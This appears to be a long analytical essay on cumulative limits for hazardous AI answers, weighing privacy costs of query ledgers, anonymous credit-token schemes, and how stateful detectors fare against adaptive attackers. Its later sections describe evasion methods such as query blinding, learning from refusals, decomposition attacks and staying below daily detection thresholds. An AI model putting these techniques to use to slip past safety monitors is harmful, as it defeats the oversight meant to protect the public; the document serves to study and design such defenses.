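If keeping a history deters people from asking questions, a hazard ledger would deter them mostly from asking about the subjects it counts. A nurse might hesitate to ask which drug combinations are lethal, or a parent which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The ledger might also deter some attackers, but a determined one could open another account, which the nurse has no reason to do.

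### Text, embeddings, hashes and scores

The examples so far mostly concern readable text, but a service can instead keep an embedding, a hash or just a running score, each of which reveals less than the text.

| What the service keeps | What someone who obtains it can learn | What the limit loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Everything the user wrote, with its context | Nothing |
| Embeddings | The subject, and often the wording of short passages | Some of the detail needed to recheck old answers |
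| Hashes | Whether the user sent a particular text, if someone can guess it | The ability to recognize a reworded question |
| One hazard score | That the service considers the user risky, and how risky | Any knowledge of which pieces the user already has |

Text can often be recovered from its embedding, even though the embedding means nothing to a human reader. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts with a guess at the hidden text and computes the guess's embedding. A trained model compares this with the target embedding and corrects the guess, and the steps repeat until the two embeddings nearly match. The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about two dozen words) exactly. On a set of clinical notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names.

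Longer passages are harder to recover word for word, and Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings spoils the reconstruction but hardly affects searches. Their method also needs access to the encoder that made the embeddings, but keeping the encoder secret is only a partial defense. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, well enough to infer some of what the original documents were about.

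TwinGate's encoder is trained to capture the purpose of a question, so it may preserve less of the wording. That would do little to reassure most people, because the purpose is often more sensitive than the phrasing, and an encoder that works well has to preserve the purpose.

Nobody can reverse a good hash, but anyone who can compute the same hash can test a guess. They could hash ten thousand common questions about abortion, for example, and look for matches among the stored hashes. A secret salt like Blacklight's stops a thief who steals only the hashes, but it would not stop the company itself or a court that orders the company to run the test. Hashes of exact text are also nearly useless for a cumulative limit on language, since changing one word changes the hash.

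Storing only a single score for each user comes closest to keeping no history. A thief couldn't learn from the score what anyone asked, but it could still cast suspicion on the user. If an account has used 0.9 of a budget of 1.0 for biological hazards, its owner has received answers that the service regards as dangerous. An investigator could ask for every account above 0.7 and get a list of suspects without reading any chats. Someone who sees the score before and after a conversation can also learn whether that conversation raised it.

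Even a refusal on the user's own screen can reveal that the account's score is high. If a husband and wife share a login and he is refused an answer to a mild chemistry question, he may conclude that she has been asking more dangerous ones.

Deleting users' conversations and keeping only a score protects them from snooping, but it also makes the score hard to dispute. A toxicology student with a score of 0.9 would no longer have her best evidence that she was preparing for an exam.

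OpenAI relied on a similar trade-off in the copyright case. For chats unrelated to the publishers' work, it proposed giving the publishers classifier labels for each conversation's subject instead of the text. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over the full text anyway, which would have been impossible if the company had kept only the labels.

### If the logs exist anyway

The strong reply from people who favor histories is that the services already have the logs. OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*. It keeps them so that users can return to old chats, and for billing, debugging and abuse investigations. The copyright plaintiffs got their 20 million chats even though no ledger of hazardous answers existed. Refusing to count those answers would not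 have protected any of the users, so it seems unfair to blame the cumulative limit for all the harm of storing conversations.

The reply is right about saved chats. Someone with three years of saved conversations is already exposed to courts, thieves and contractors, and adding a score changes little. Objections to a ledger should focus on what it adds to that exposure, which depends on how long it is kept, what it links together and how the company uses it.

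The ledger must keep some trace of a deleted chat, possibly for months, because otherwise anyone could reset their total by clearing their history. An account already links a person's chats, but a service that wants to catch people with several accounts has to match payment cards, phone numbers or devices, and may end up connecting a work account to a private one that its owner kept separate on purpose. The company would also use the ledger against the person it describes, whereas a contractor who rates an anonymous chat for politeness has no power over whoever wrote it.

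The reply is weaker for temporary chats. OpenAI and Anthropic keep these for up to 30 days, and during that time a ledger would only have to link the existing text to the user's other chats. After that, the ledger would be the only record left. Even the 30-day limit is uncertain, because Wang's preservation order to OpenAI covered temporary chats awaiting deletion.

The reply fails almost completely under zero data retention, because any history of the content would be new and would bring all the risks of keeping one. OpenAI told customers at the time that the same order did not affect those with zero data retention, since there was nothing to preserve. A law firm with this arrangement kept its clients' secrets out of the dispute, which a person who had only deleted a chat could not do.

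A service that sets a cumulative limit has to decide whether to count temporary chats, which people use to avoid leaving a record. If it exempts them, an attacker can evade the limit by switching to a temporary chat before asking. Counting them would override the choice of users who may be asking about an illness or a violent partner. The service could keep only a score for these chats, but a score is least effective against decomposition attacks, which are the reason for keeping a history in the first place.

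Whether a query history is worth its risks also depends on what it prevents. Even a perfect history would not stop an attacker who does just as well with a downloadable model, as one of Brown and colleagues' simulated attackers did. Every honest user would still bear the risks of being recorded. The case for keeping a history is much stronger where a company's model can give help that no downloadable model can. That would favor recording queries on only a few subjects, and only for the strongest models.

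## The case for counting without identifying the user

Most harms of a ledger, like those of AOL's file of searches, depend on a link between a person and everything they have asked. Cryptographers have worked for decades on ways to enforce limits without such a link. Their main tool is the anonymous credential, a cryptographic token that proves a right, such as a remaining allowance, without revealing who holds it. An AI service could use one to check that a user was still within a cumulative limit without identifying them or seeing what they had asked before.

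### Three questions a week

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a scheme that lets someone use a service up to *n* times in each period without revealing who they are. In one of its examples, an online game company wants to stop a million people from playing on one license, but the players don't want the company to track them.

The user and the service first agree on a random seed that only the user knows. The service signs the seed and the user's secret key without seeing either. After that, the user's software can calculate one serial number for each permitted use:

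serial number = *f*(seed, period, *i*), for *i* = 1, 2, …, *n*

The function *f* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but its results look random to anyone without the seed. The software sends the serial number with a zero-knowledge proof that the number comes from a signed seed, for the current period, with *i* no greater than *n*. The proof reveals nothing else. The service checks the proof and looks for the serial number on its list of used numbers.

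With *n* = 3 and a period of one week, a user's numbers might look like this (real ones are far longer):

| Week | *i* = 1 | *i* = 2 | *i* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5170 | 0926 | 8843 |
| 2 | 3318 | 7402 | 6095 |

In week 1 the service receives 5170, 0926 and 8843 among thousands of other numbers, and it can't tell that these three come from the same user. The user can't produce a valid proof for a fourth number, so a fourth question would have to reuse one of the three, and the service would find that number on its list. In week 2 the allowance refills automatically, and the service can delete the first week's list because those numbers no longer pass the check.

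Everyone has to use the same label for the period. If the service gave one user a slightly different label, it could recognize that user's requests.

Camenisch and colleagues' scheme also identifies users who exceed the limit. Each request carries a tag that mixes the user's public key with a random number from the service. The service learns nothing from one tag, but it can calculate the key from two tags with the same serial number. An optional extension then lets it work out all of that user's other serial numbers, past and future. The risk of being identified deters cheating where several checkpoints can't compare lists in time. A single AI company could look up each serial number before answering and refuse any repeat, leaving the user anonymous. That would be kinder to someone whose app crashed and sent the same request twice.

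*Rate-limiting nullifiers*, which developers around the cryptocurrency Ethereum invented in 2019, apply the same idea to messaging networks ("nullifier" is another word for the serial number). Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, a February 2026 proposal for using language models anonymously, build on them. In their version, each request includes a point on a straight line:

*y* = *k* + *a* × *x*

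Here *k* is the user's secret key, *a* is a slope that changes with each permitted use, and *x* is a hash of the message. Suppose *k* is 7 and *a* is 3. A message with *x* = 2 gives *y* = 13. This point alone does not reveal *k*, because lines of any slope can pass through it. If the user uses the same allowance again, a message with *x* = 5 gives *y* = 22. The two points fix the slope at (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3 and the key at 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Anyone who works out the key can claim the user's deposit.

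### A balance that only the user knows

A count of uses treats every question alike, but a hazard budget needs a different charge for each answer. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, describe a scheme that allows this. It works in four steps:

1. The service issues a signed token worth, say, 100 credits. The token contains a serial number that the user's software chose at random and kept hidden.
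2. To spend credits, the software reveals the serial number and the amount. It proves that the token is genuine and holds at least that much, without revealing the balance.
3. The service checks that nobody has used the serial number before and adds it to its list.
4. The service signs a new token for the remaining balance, with a new serial number. It sees neither.

In Schlesinger and Katz's example, Alice buys 1,000 credits, spends 50 on one request and is left with a new token worth 950. When a user spends the new token, the service can't link it to the old one.

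The service can also return some of the credits a user spends. This suits a hazard budget because nobody knows exactly how much an answer will give away until the model has written it. The service could hold the most credits the answer might use and return the rest afterwards. The table applies this to the earlier example of a person with a budget of 1.0 whose answers each use 0.3. The budget is now 100 credits, each answer uses 30, and the service holds 50.

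| Request | Balance before | Held | Returned | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | Not enough to hold 50 | – | 40 |

The service refuses the third answer, although the user had 40 credits and the answer would have used only 30. The ordinary ledger in the earlier example allowed it. To avoid this, the service could write the answer first, work out the charge, and ask for exactly 30 credits before showing it. But it would then waste computing time on answers it had to withhold because users had too few credits, and it couldn't display a reply while the model was still writing it. Harmless questions need not use any credits, since the scheme allows a deduction of zero.

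The company would have no record of how much of their budget each user had used. If an investigator asked for every user who had used more than 0.7 of their budget, as in the example of stored scores, the company could provide only a list of random serial numbers.

A user can spend credits from a token on only one answer at a time, because each transaction has to produce the token for the next. That stops someone from spending their last 30 credits on two answers at once. It would also slow down people who run many AI agents in parallel.

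Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), from a company that protects websites against attacks, suggests deducting more credit for suspicious requests, so that an attacker runs out sooner. The deductions add up across requests without the service linking those requests to each other. However, the service sets each deduction by looking at a single request, so the innocent-looking pieces of a decomposition attack might use almost no credit.

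### Running costs and progress toward a standard

Cryptographers have greatly reduced the computation these schemes need. Exponentiations are the slow step in this kind of cryptography, and an earlier design needed 57 + 68*k* of them for each use to keep the chance of cheating to 1 in 2*ᵏ*. Keeping that chance to about one in a million (*k* = 20) took 1,417 exponentiations. Camenisch and colleagues, who set out to improve that design, needed 35, though of a somewhat more complex kind.

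Times in the table are for one use. Cloudflare measured the first two schemes with credentials good for up to 1,000 uses.

| Scheme | What it limits | Time for the user | Time for the service | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials | Number of uses | 0.7 ms | 0.7 ms | Standards group stopped work in July 2026 |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens | Total of varying charges | 2.2 ms | 1.8 ms | Draft by individuals, with a working demonstration |
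| Rate-limiting nullifiers | Messages in each period | About 150 ms or more | – | In use on messaging and blockchain networks |
| ZK API usage credits | Total of varying charges | – | – | Proposal, with a partial demonstration |

Credit tokens would add little to the cost of running a chatbot. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in 2025. Checking a token for each message would take about 53 processor cores running continuously, based on Cloudflare's timing. Storing the used serial numbers, at 32 bytes each, would take 576 gigabytes a week.

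Rate-limiting nullifiers (RLN) are slower for the user. Waku, a messaging network that uses them, reports that generating a proof took 0.15 seconds in its tests. *Offloading RLN in Waku with Trusted Execution Environments* gives a time of several hundred milliseconds on a modern laptop and much longer on a phone. More than 90% of the data behind each proof changes only when someone joins or leaves the network, and *Speeding up RLN proofs* describes how to prepare that part in advance and generate proofs about three times as fast. *Rate-Limiting Nullifiers for Gasless Sequencer Admission in Ethereum Layer-2 Rollups* (Şen, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a working payment network that uses the nullifiers to enforce a quota of free transactions.

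Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) let a user show a credential a fixed number of times without the uses being linked to one another. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had adopted the idea as a project. The group dropped the project on July 22 because it could not find an attractive version that would stay private against quantum computers, according to the public record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz-Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026).

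Patton (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that every use of such a credential involves the same secret number, which a quantum computer could use to link the uses. An AI company that stored these records beside its chat logs might one day be able to sort old chats by user. Credit tokens don't have this weakness, because each serial number is new and the service signs it in a form that hides it perfectly. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge credit tokens but could not link old ones.

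Credit tokens are less advanced as a standard. The February 2026 draft came from individuals at Google and was due to expire in August. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, a slide deck for an IETF meeting, describes Google and Cloudflare as "exploring deployment" to limit the request rates of AI agents. That would protect websites from too much traffic, which is much simpler than measuring hazardous help.

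### What the service still learns

The service still has to read the question, and usually the answer, to set the charge. In the discussion below Crapis and Buterin's proposal, one commenter argued that a long-term user's prompts would identify them anyway. Another replied that the scheme only separates payments from people, and that other tools have to protect the content. Someone who discusses their own thesis may indeed be easy to identify. But an investigator would have to identify the writer of each conversation separately, while the reporters who traced the AOL user had to identify her only once to connect her to all her searches.

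Technical traces can also link a user's requests. Schlesinger and Katz warn that their scheme does not hide a user's internet address, the time of a payment or its amount. A former engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, added in the same discussion that the length and speed of replies could reveal users' identities. The engineer cited a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models, that its developers have since fixed. The flaw let an observer tell from response times whether two requests began with the same text.

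The engineer also found a small design error in one version of the proposal that could undo the anonymity. Each request included an encrypted refund total that the service had signed after the previous request, so the service could follow a user from one request to the next. Crapis then added a step to disguise the total each time.

Most people want to find their old chats when they log in. If the company stores those chats under an account, an anonymous budget adds little privacy. It would help more with temporary chats, which could count against the same hidden balance as saved ones without adding anything to the account's record.

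Anonymity also makes it harder to respond to misuse. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, accepts that controls that depend on identifying the abuser won't work. A company that found plans for an attack in an anonymous chat would not know which account to close. With credit tokens, it could refuse to issue the next token, which would cancel the user's whole balance. Crapis and Buterin would have users put down a second deposit that the company can destroy, but not keep, if they break its rules. The company therefore can't profit from false accusations, and the public can see how often it destroys deposits. Under either system, users may have to give up their anonymity to dispute a decision.

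### Charges that depend on earlier answers

A balance works only when deductions add up. Like a single stored score, it doesn't show whether a user has pieces A, B and C of a dangerous set or asked for A three times. The service could deduct for every piece as if the user already had the other two, but then a student who needs only piece A would lose as much of their balance as the full set requires.

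A more elaborate credential could help by holding, besides a balance, a hidden yes-or-no entry for whether each piece has been released to the user. Before releasing C, the service would require proof that the user did not already hold both A and B, and then mark C as released. Zero-knowledge proofs can express such a rule, although none of the four schemes in the table includes it.

This would work only for sets that the service had listed in advance. Recognizing an unlisted combination requires comparing the new request with the text of earlier answers. The user could keep that text, but would then have to prove that a classifier had been run on all of it and found no danger. Proving that a large model ran correctly is far more work than proving that a balance is at least 30.

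### One credential for each person

All these schemes set a limit per credential, so somebody has to make sure each person gets only one. The company could check a phone number or an identity document when it issues the token. Its records would then show that an account received this month's allowance, but not how the person used it. In Cloudflare's design for AI agents, the company that runs the agents limits how many tokens each user gets, and it risks losing the token issuer's trust if it hands out too many.

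Anonymity makes cheating harder to spot. A company can notice that ten ordinary accounts share a payment card and ask related questions, but when questions arrive under ten anonymous credentials, it has no accounts to compare. *Speeding up RLN proofs* warns that someone can create many identities and stay below the limit on each, and recommends that creating an identity should cost something.

Crapis and Buterin rely on cost alone. Anyone can join by making a deposit, and a larger deposit allows more requests. That's reasonable when the aim is to get paid for computing time. If the limit is meant to prevent harm, though, a wealthy attacker could buy a larger allowance of dangerous help.

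People can also trade allowances. Ten people who never ask about pathogens could sell theirs to one person who does. Willison (2026) describes a market in which resellers pool access to language models and sell it at a discount, using free trials and sometimes stolen credit cards. Credit tokens would be easy to sell in that market. Schlesinger and Katz recommend making a payment of zero credits to transfer a token safely, because this produces a new token that the old owner can't use.

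A memory shared by all users could partly make up for this. TwinGate, which looks for requests with a common harmful purpose, already works without accounts, so a company could run it alongside anonymous budgets. The company would then have to store the purpose of every request, though not who sent it.

Lost credentials are a further problem. Users can't regain credits by reusing a copy of an old token, because the service has already recorded its serial number. But a user who has spent 95 of 100 credits could delete the token, report a broken phone and ask for a replacement. The service can't tell how much was left. If it issues a full token, anyone can reset their budget this way, and if it issues nothing, people who really did lose their phones have no credits until the next period.

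Schlesinger and Katz address a related accident, in which the connection fails after the service has recorded a payment but before the user receives the new token. They require the service to keep the new token available for a while so the user can collect it. Backups would protect more people, but a backup made before the latest payment holds only a used token.

### Clio and the study of groups

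Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, hides individuals by reporting only on groups of conversations. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries and drops groups that come from too few users. A model writes a title and description for each group, and analysts see these descriptions instead of the conversations.

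Analyzing conversations in aggregate, without identifying users, can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines, although none of their conversations broke the rules on its own. But to act on such a finding, the company has to trace the group back to its accounts, which removes the anonymity.

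Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions and on the minimum group size, so it has no mathematical guarantee. *Urania*, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google published in 2025, provides one by using differential privacy. It groups the conversations with a method that adds random noise, then chooses keywords for each group from noisy counts. A language model writes each group's description from those keywords, without access to the chats.

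Because of this guarantee, a company can't use the results to determine whether a particular person has had too much help. It could still use them to set prices. If a group of questions about an unlisted hazard started to grow, the company could charge everyone more for those answers.

### Ledgers on a device or in secure hardware

A credit token is already a small ledger on the user's device. The device could also hold a full history, encrypted and signed by the service. If each version had its own serial number, the service could reject an old copy just as it rejects a used token. The service would still have to stop users from deleting the whole history and starting again.

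Business customers who store their own histories, as OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed, risk losing their contracts if they tamper with those histories. An individual attacker would have good reason to tamper with a history they held, so the service couldn't trust software on the attacker's device to read it accurately.

One way around this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides its data from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The messaging app Signal uses enclaves to count wrong guesses at a user's PIN. Several enclaves maintain the count jointly, so Signal can't reset it by restoring an old copy of one enclave.

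An enclave, a protected area of hardware on an AI company's servers, could hold the text of the answers a user has already received, compare it with each new request, and reveal to the company only whether to allow the next answer. Unlike a hidden balance, it could detect a combination of pieces of information that nobody had listed. But the model that makes this comparison would also have to run inside the enclave, which costs far more than keeping a count.

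The history would still exist, though, and its safety would depend on the hardware. In 2018 researchers extracted secrets from Intel's enclaves with an attack called Foreshadow, and others have since found further flaws. A thief who broke into an enclave full of histories could read them, while one who stole a list of used serial numbers would learn nothing about what anyone asked.

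## Whether detection survives users who adapt

Most of the detection rates given so far were measured against attackers who did little to hide. An adaptive attacker knows or infers that a defense exists and changes behavior to avoid detection. A cumulative limit has to hold against adaptive attackers, because they have the strongest reasons to get around it. The best evidence on whether it can comes from image classifiers, where researchers have been attacking and repairing stateful defenses since 2019.

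### What a disguise costs

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture needs an image that still looks like that picture, so the queries in any attack converge on a near-copy of the original. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight around this constraint. An attacker can try to escape a detector that looks for near-copies by altering each image further before sending it. But the classifier then labels the altered image, and the attacker has to guess what label the intended image would have received. This guess becomes less reliable as the alteration gets stronger.

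Chen and colleagues call this *query blinding*, after blind signatures, which let a service sign something without seeing it. They tested it against their own per-account detector, using simple alterations, such as changing the brightness, and a learned alteration, in which a neural network disguises the pictures. The table gives results for the NES attack.

| Disguise | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
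|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Brightness, strong | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
| Learned | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

These attacks also used other settings that need fewer queries, so their totals can't be compared with those for the undisguised attack. The two brightness rows show the trade-off, since the stronger disguise lowered the success rate and nearly doubled the number of queries, which gave the detector more chances to flag the attack.

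The learned disguise worked best, but it was still detected 97 times for each mislabeled image. At a hypothetical price of $2 per account, that comes to $194. The detector can fire at most once every 51 queries, or about 263 times in 13,400 queries, so the disguise prevented nearly two thirds of the possible detections. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels would have caught the same attack only 12 times.

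The figure of 97 could fall with a better disguise. Chen and colleagues trained this one to defeat the raw-pixel comparison rather than their encoder, and they expected that later work might improve it. They had also trained the encoder on the same kinds of simple alteration they later used as disguises, which favors the defense in the brightness rows.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later found that blinded attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on average against Blacklight and against PIHA, a similar defense that also compares hashes. But on photographs of celebrities' faces, a blinded version of the Boundary Attack succeeded 96% of the time against Blacklight and 54% against PIHA.

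### Refusals as information

Blinding involves guesswork, because the attacker doesn't know how strong the disguise has to be. In 2023 Feng and colleagues raised the success rate of attacks on four stateful defenses from near 0% to near 100% by learning from the defenses' refusals.

Blacklight rejects flagged queries without banning anyone, so an attacker learns whether each query was flagged. Chen's detector gives the attacker that information only once per account.

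A refusal can also reveal the secret it is meant to protect. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim analyzed this problem for databases in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), and Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, present one of Nissim's examples. A database holds three secret numbers. An analyst asks for their sum, gets 15, and then asks for the largest. The auditor refuses any answer that would reveal one of the numbers, so it looks up the largest and refuses. The analyst can then infer that all three numbers are 5, because the auditor would have revealed any larger maximum.

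An analyst who knows that three numbers add up to 15 might ask for the largest. If it were 7, the system could safely answer, because the analyst could not tell which number was 7 or what the other two were. The answer is unsafe only if the largest is 5, because then all three must be 5. The analyst can work this out too, so refusing to answer discloses all three numbers.

In another of Nissim's examples, a refusal and a later answer together reveal three secret numbers. The numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the analyst must not learn any of them to within 1. The analyst asks for the sum of the first two, and the auditor refuses. These numbers must be either both close to 0 or both close to 100, because otherwise their sum would not reveal either one to within 1. The analyst then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers and gets 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100,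 so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. The auditor gave this answer because it ignored what its refusal had revealed.

Kenthapadi and colleagues address this by having the auditor decide without looking at the true answer. The auditor uses only the new query and the earlier queries and answers, all of which the analyst already has. It refuses if any numbers consistent with those answers would make the new answer unsafe. If the analyst knows that three numbers sum to 15 and asks for the largest, all three could be 5, and answering "5" would then reveal them all. The auditor therefore refuses whatever the numbers are. The analyst could have run the same check (hence "simulatable"), so they learn nothing from the refusal. But the auditor also refuses when the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, even though an answer would have been safe.

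*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) describes another remedy, in which the auditor works out what each refusal reveals and takes that into account when judging later queries. In the second example, such an auditor would have had reason to refuse the second sum too.

### Setting the charge before writing the answer

A hazard budget can leak information in the same way. Suppose a user with 0.2 of a budget left asks whether a certain substance would work for a dangerous purpose. A "no" would reveal almost nothing, but a "yes" would use 0.3. If the service writes the answer before calculating how much of the budget it uses, it sends a "no" and withholds a "yes", so the user can infer "yes" from a refusal.

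The service could follow the database remedy by basing the charge on the question alone and setting it for the most revealing answer it could give. The user with 0.2 left would then be refused in both cases.

The credit tokens that Schlesinger and Katz describe can work this way if the service holds the maximum charge before it writes the answer. Users know their own balance, so they learn nothing about the answer from a refusal. A more generous service would write the answer first and then ask for the exact charge, but this leaks information, because users could infer from the charge alone how dangerous the unseen answer was.

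The remedy carries over only in part. It can protect the withheld answer but not the service's information about what is dangerous, because it assumes that the analyst knows the auditor's rule. A hazard ledger depends on a classifier, and perhaps on a catalogue of dangerous combinations, both of which a company would want to keep secret. Suppose the service answers a question about piece C for a new user but refuses it to someone who already has A and B. Anyone who sees both results learns that the three pieces belong together, even if the service refused without first checking its answer. Publishing the rule would make refusals predictable, but it would also give everyone the catalogue.

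Some of the monitors OpenAI describes check the response itself, so a refusal can reveal something about the answer. This matters most when a question has only a few possible answers. Someone who asks outright for dangerous instructions learns little from a refusal, because they already knew the instructions were dangerous.

The wording of a refusal can also reveal information. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. A reason helps an honest user rephrase the question or appeal the refusal, but it also shows an attacker what to change.

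### Delayed bans

One defense is to delay acting on a detection so that the attacker can't tell what prompted the action. Chen and colleagues keep their encoder secret, so an attacker can learn about it only from the timing of bans. They measure what the attacker learns in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

If the service bans accounts immediately, an attacker who tries to learn as much as possible per query gets about 5.6 bits from each account. Imitating a model usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, so Chen and colleagues expect even this attacker to need thousands of accounts.

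Delaying bans reduces the number of moments at which they can occur. If no user sends more than 2²⁰ queries (about a million), and the service bans an account only when its query count reaches a power of two, such as 64, 128 or 256, there are 21 possible moments. A ban then reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. However, an attacker detected just after the 64th query can continue until the 128th. A finer schedule, with each possible moment at a query count 10% higher than the last, allows fewer queries after detection but reveals more.

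| When the service bans the account | Most that one ban can reveal | Accounts needed for the best disguised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | About 20 bits | 97 |
| At the next power of two | 4.4 bits | About 49 |
| At the next 10% step | 6.7 bits | 88 |

By the same reasoning, an immediate ban could reveal up to 20 bits, since it could come at any of a million queries. An attacker would have to send a huge number of queries per account to learn close to that much.

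Delays suit image classifiers because an attacker who needs thousands of labels gains little from one more, but a language model's next answer may complete a dangerous set. If a service detected a six-question attack at the fourth question, even a short delay would let the attacker finish. The service could refuse the answer at once and delay only the ban, but the refusal would reveal the detection. MalProtect, the malware defense, avoids this by returning its ordinary label "malware". A chatbot could do something similar only by giving false answers, some of them to honest users.

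### The price of a lower threshold

Another reply is to make the detector more sensitive, so that even well-disguised queries count as matches. Hooda and colleagues work out what this costs in false alarms. In their simplest model, the defense rounds every value in an image to the nearest whole number and flags a query if it rounds to the same result as an earlier one. Natural images lie close to whole numbers, and the attacker adds random noise to them. The limit on detection is

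detection rate ≤ 1 − *P* × (1 − false alarm rate)

where *P* is the probability that the noise changes the rounded result of an image that starts exactly on whole numbers. For an "image" with only one value, the limits are:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Limit with no false alarms | Limit with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 71% |
| 1 | 38% | 44% |

In this example, doubling the noise lowers the limit much more than accepting 10% false alarms raises it.

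Hooda and colleagues then prove a more general limit on detection for defenses that flag a query when its features are within some distance of an earlier query's. The limit falls as the attacker's queries spread out and rises as ordinary queries lie further apart. They tested this on Blacklight and PIHA with two collections of a million images each. Every gain in detection brought more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened as the attack queries spread out. On the larger images, both defenses did poorly once the noise in the attack queries exceeded a low level.

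The proof covers defenses that compare the new query with each earlier one separately. It does not rule out better results from a defense that adds up many weak resemblances.

### Comparing whole sequences

Li, Zhang and colleagues built a defense called QPA that links each new image to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is so low that the two are probably unrelated. Linked images form groups, and each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links.

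QPA sums the similarities between linked queries because an adaptive attacker can keep each similarity low but still has to send many related queries. In an invented example, 201 attack images joined by 200 links of similarity 0.3 score 60, while three holiday photos joined by two links of similarity 0.8 score 1.6. Averaging would make the holiday photos look more suspicious.

A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network then examines the pattern of links. An attack tends to produce a burst of variations around one image, then a step forward and another burst, while ordinary images clump together at random. The network is used only once a group has about 15 images, because the pattern isn't clear in smaller groups.

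The next table compares QPA with the two older defenses. The adaptive attacks are those that use the defense's refusals, and the delay before detection is for undisguised attacks.

| Defense | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | False alarms, mixed images | False alarms, video frames | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 77.6% | 0.77% | 31.7% | 5 |
| PIHA | 87.7% | 0.17% | 23.7% | 5 |
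| QPA | 4.1% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 20 |

These figures are averages over six attacks and up to four image collections. Most of Blacklight's 0.77% comes from a single combination of attack and collection.

In one attack that Li, Zhang and colleagues followed closely, 97% of the queries stayed below Blacklight's similarity threshold, and the attack succeeded after 3,075 queries. Against QPA, every individual similarity was also below the threshold, but the score for the queries as a group kept rising, and the attack failed after 614 queries. When the researchers mixed four attacks together in ordinary traffic, QPA still caught at least 94% of the attack queries on average.

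QPA's highest failure rates were 20% and 18%, both on small pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that some of these attacks succeeded within ten queries, before a group was large enough for QPA to evaluate.

QPA also clears its memory every 24 hours, so an attacker could stop before detection each day and resume the next. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical because an average attack takes 6,721 queries, which would last 333 days at about 20 queries a day. But one attack they tested needed only 167 queries on small pictures, and QPA took about 45 queries to detect it. An attacker who stayed just below that number each day would finish in about four days.

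The 4.1% also comes from an attack that Feng and colleagues developed against an older kind of defense. The attack had access to QPA's refusals, but it was designed to get under a threshold for pairs of queries, not to keep a group's total score low. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that spreading the queries further apart would make existing attacks fail more often, but they did not test an attack designed to defeat QPA.

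### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent defenses use more than the similarity of individual queries. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) observe that stronger adaptive attacks have broken several earlier defenses. Their detector analyzes how the attacker updates the queries.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a defense that first groups similar images, using a low threshold, and then checks each sequence for a trend in the classifier's confidence scores. An attacker's scores show a trend because each query builds on the results of earlier ones. Stills from a security camera may be nearly identical, but their scores should show no trend over time.

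When two in seven harmless images were camera stills, this defense wrongly flagged an average of 0% of harmless images in one collection and 6% in another, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight.

Lee and colleagues also make refusals less informative. Their similarity check rounds values up or down partly at random, so the same two similar images may match on one check and not on another. In the tests, this led the adaptive attack to use a disguise that was too weak, though still about twice as strong as the one it used against Blacklight.

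They then ran two adaptive attacks against the similarity check, using 20 images from each of two collections, one of small pictures and one of larger ones. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. On the larger pictures this is a clear improvement over Blacklight, which the same attacks beat 35% and 55% of the time. On the small pictures Blacklight also stopped every attack, so that test can't show which defense is better. Blacklight's result there also conflicts with Li, Zhang and colleagues' results, in which adaptive versions of the same two attacks beat it on small pictures 82% and 98% of the time. The attacks in the newer test may have been weaker, or the query limit may have been too low, since even without a defense they needed 20,000 to 35,000 queries. With only 20 images per collection, zero successes is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

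### From pictures to questions

All these defenses rely on the attacker needing to send many queries about one picture. Even for images, this protection is limited. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who would accept any mislabeled picture could send unrelated pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. Their classifier was right 92% of the time, so the first error should come after about 13 pictures, and a detector would have no near-copies to find.

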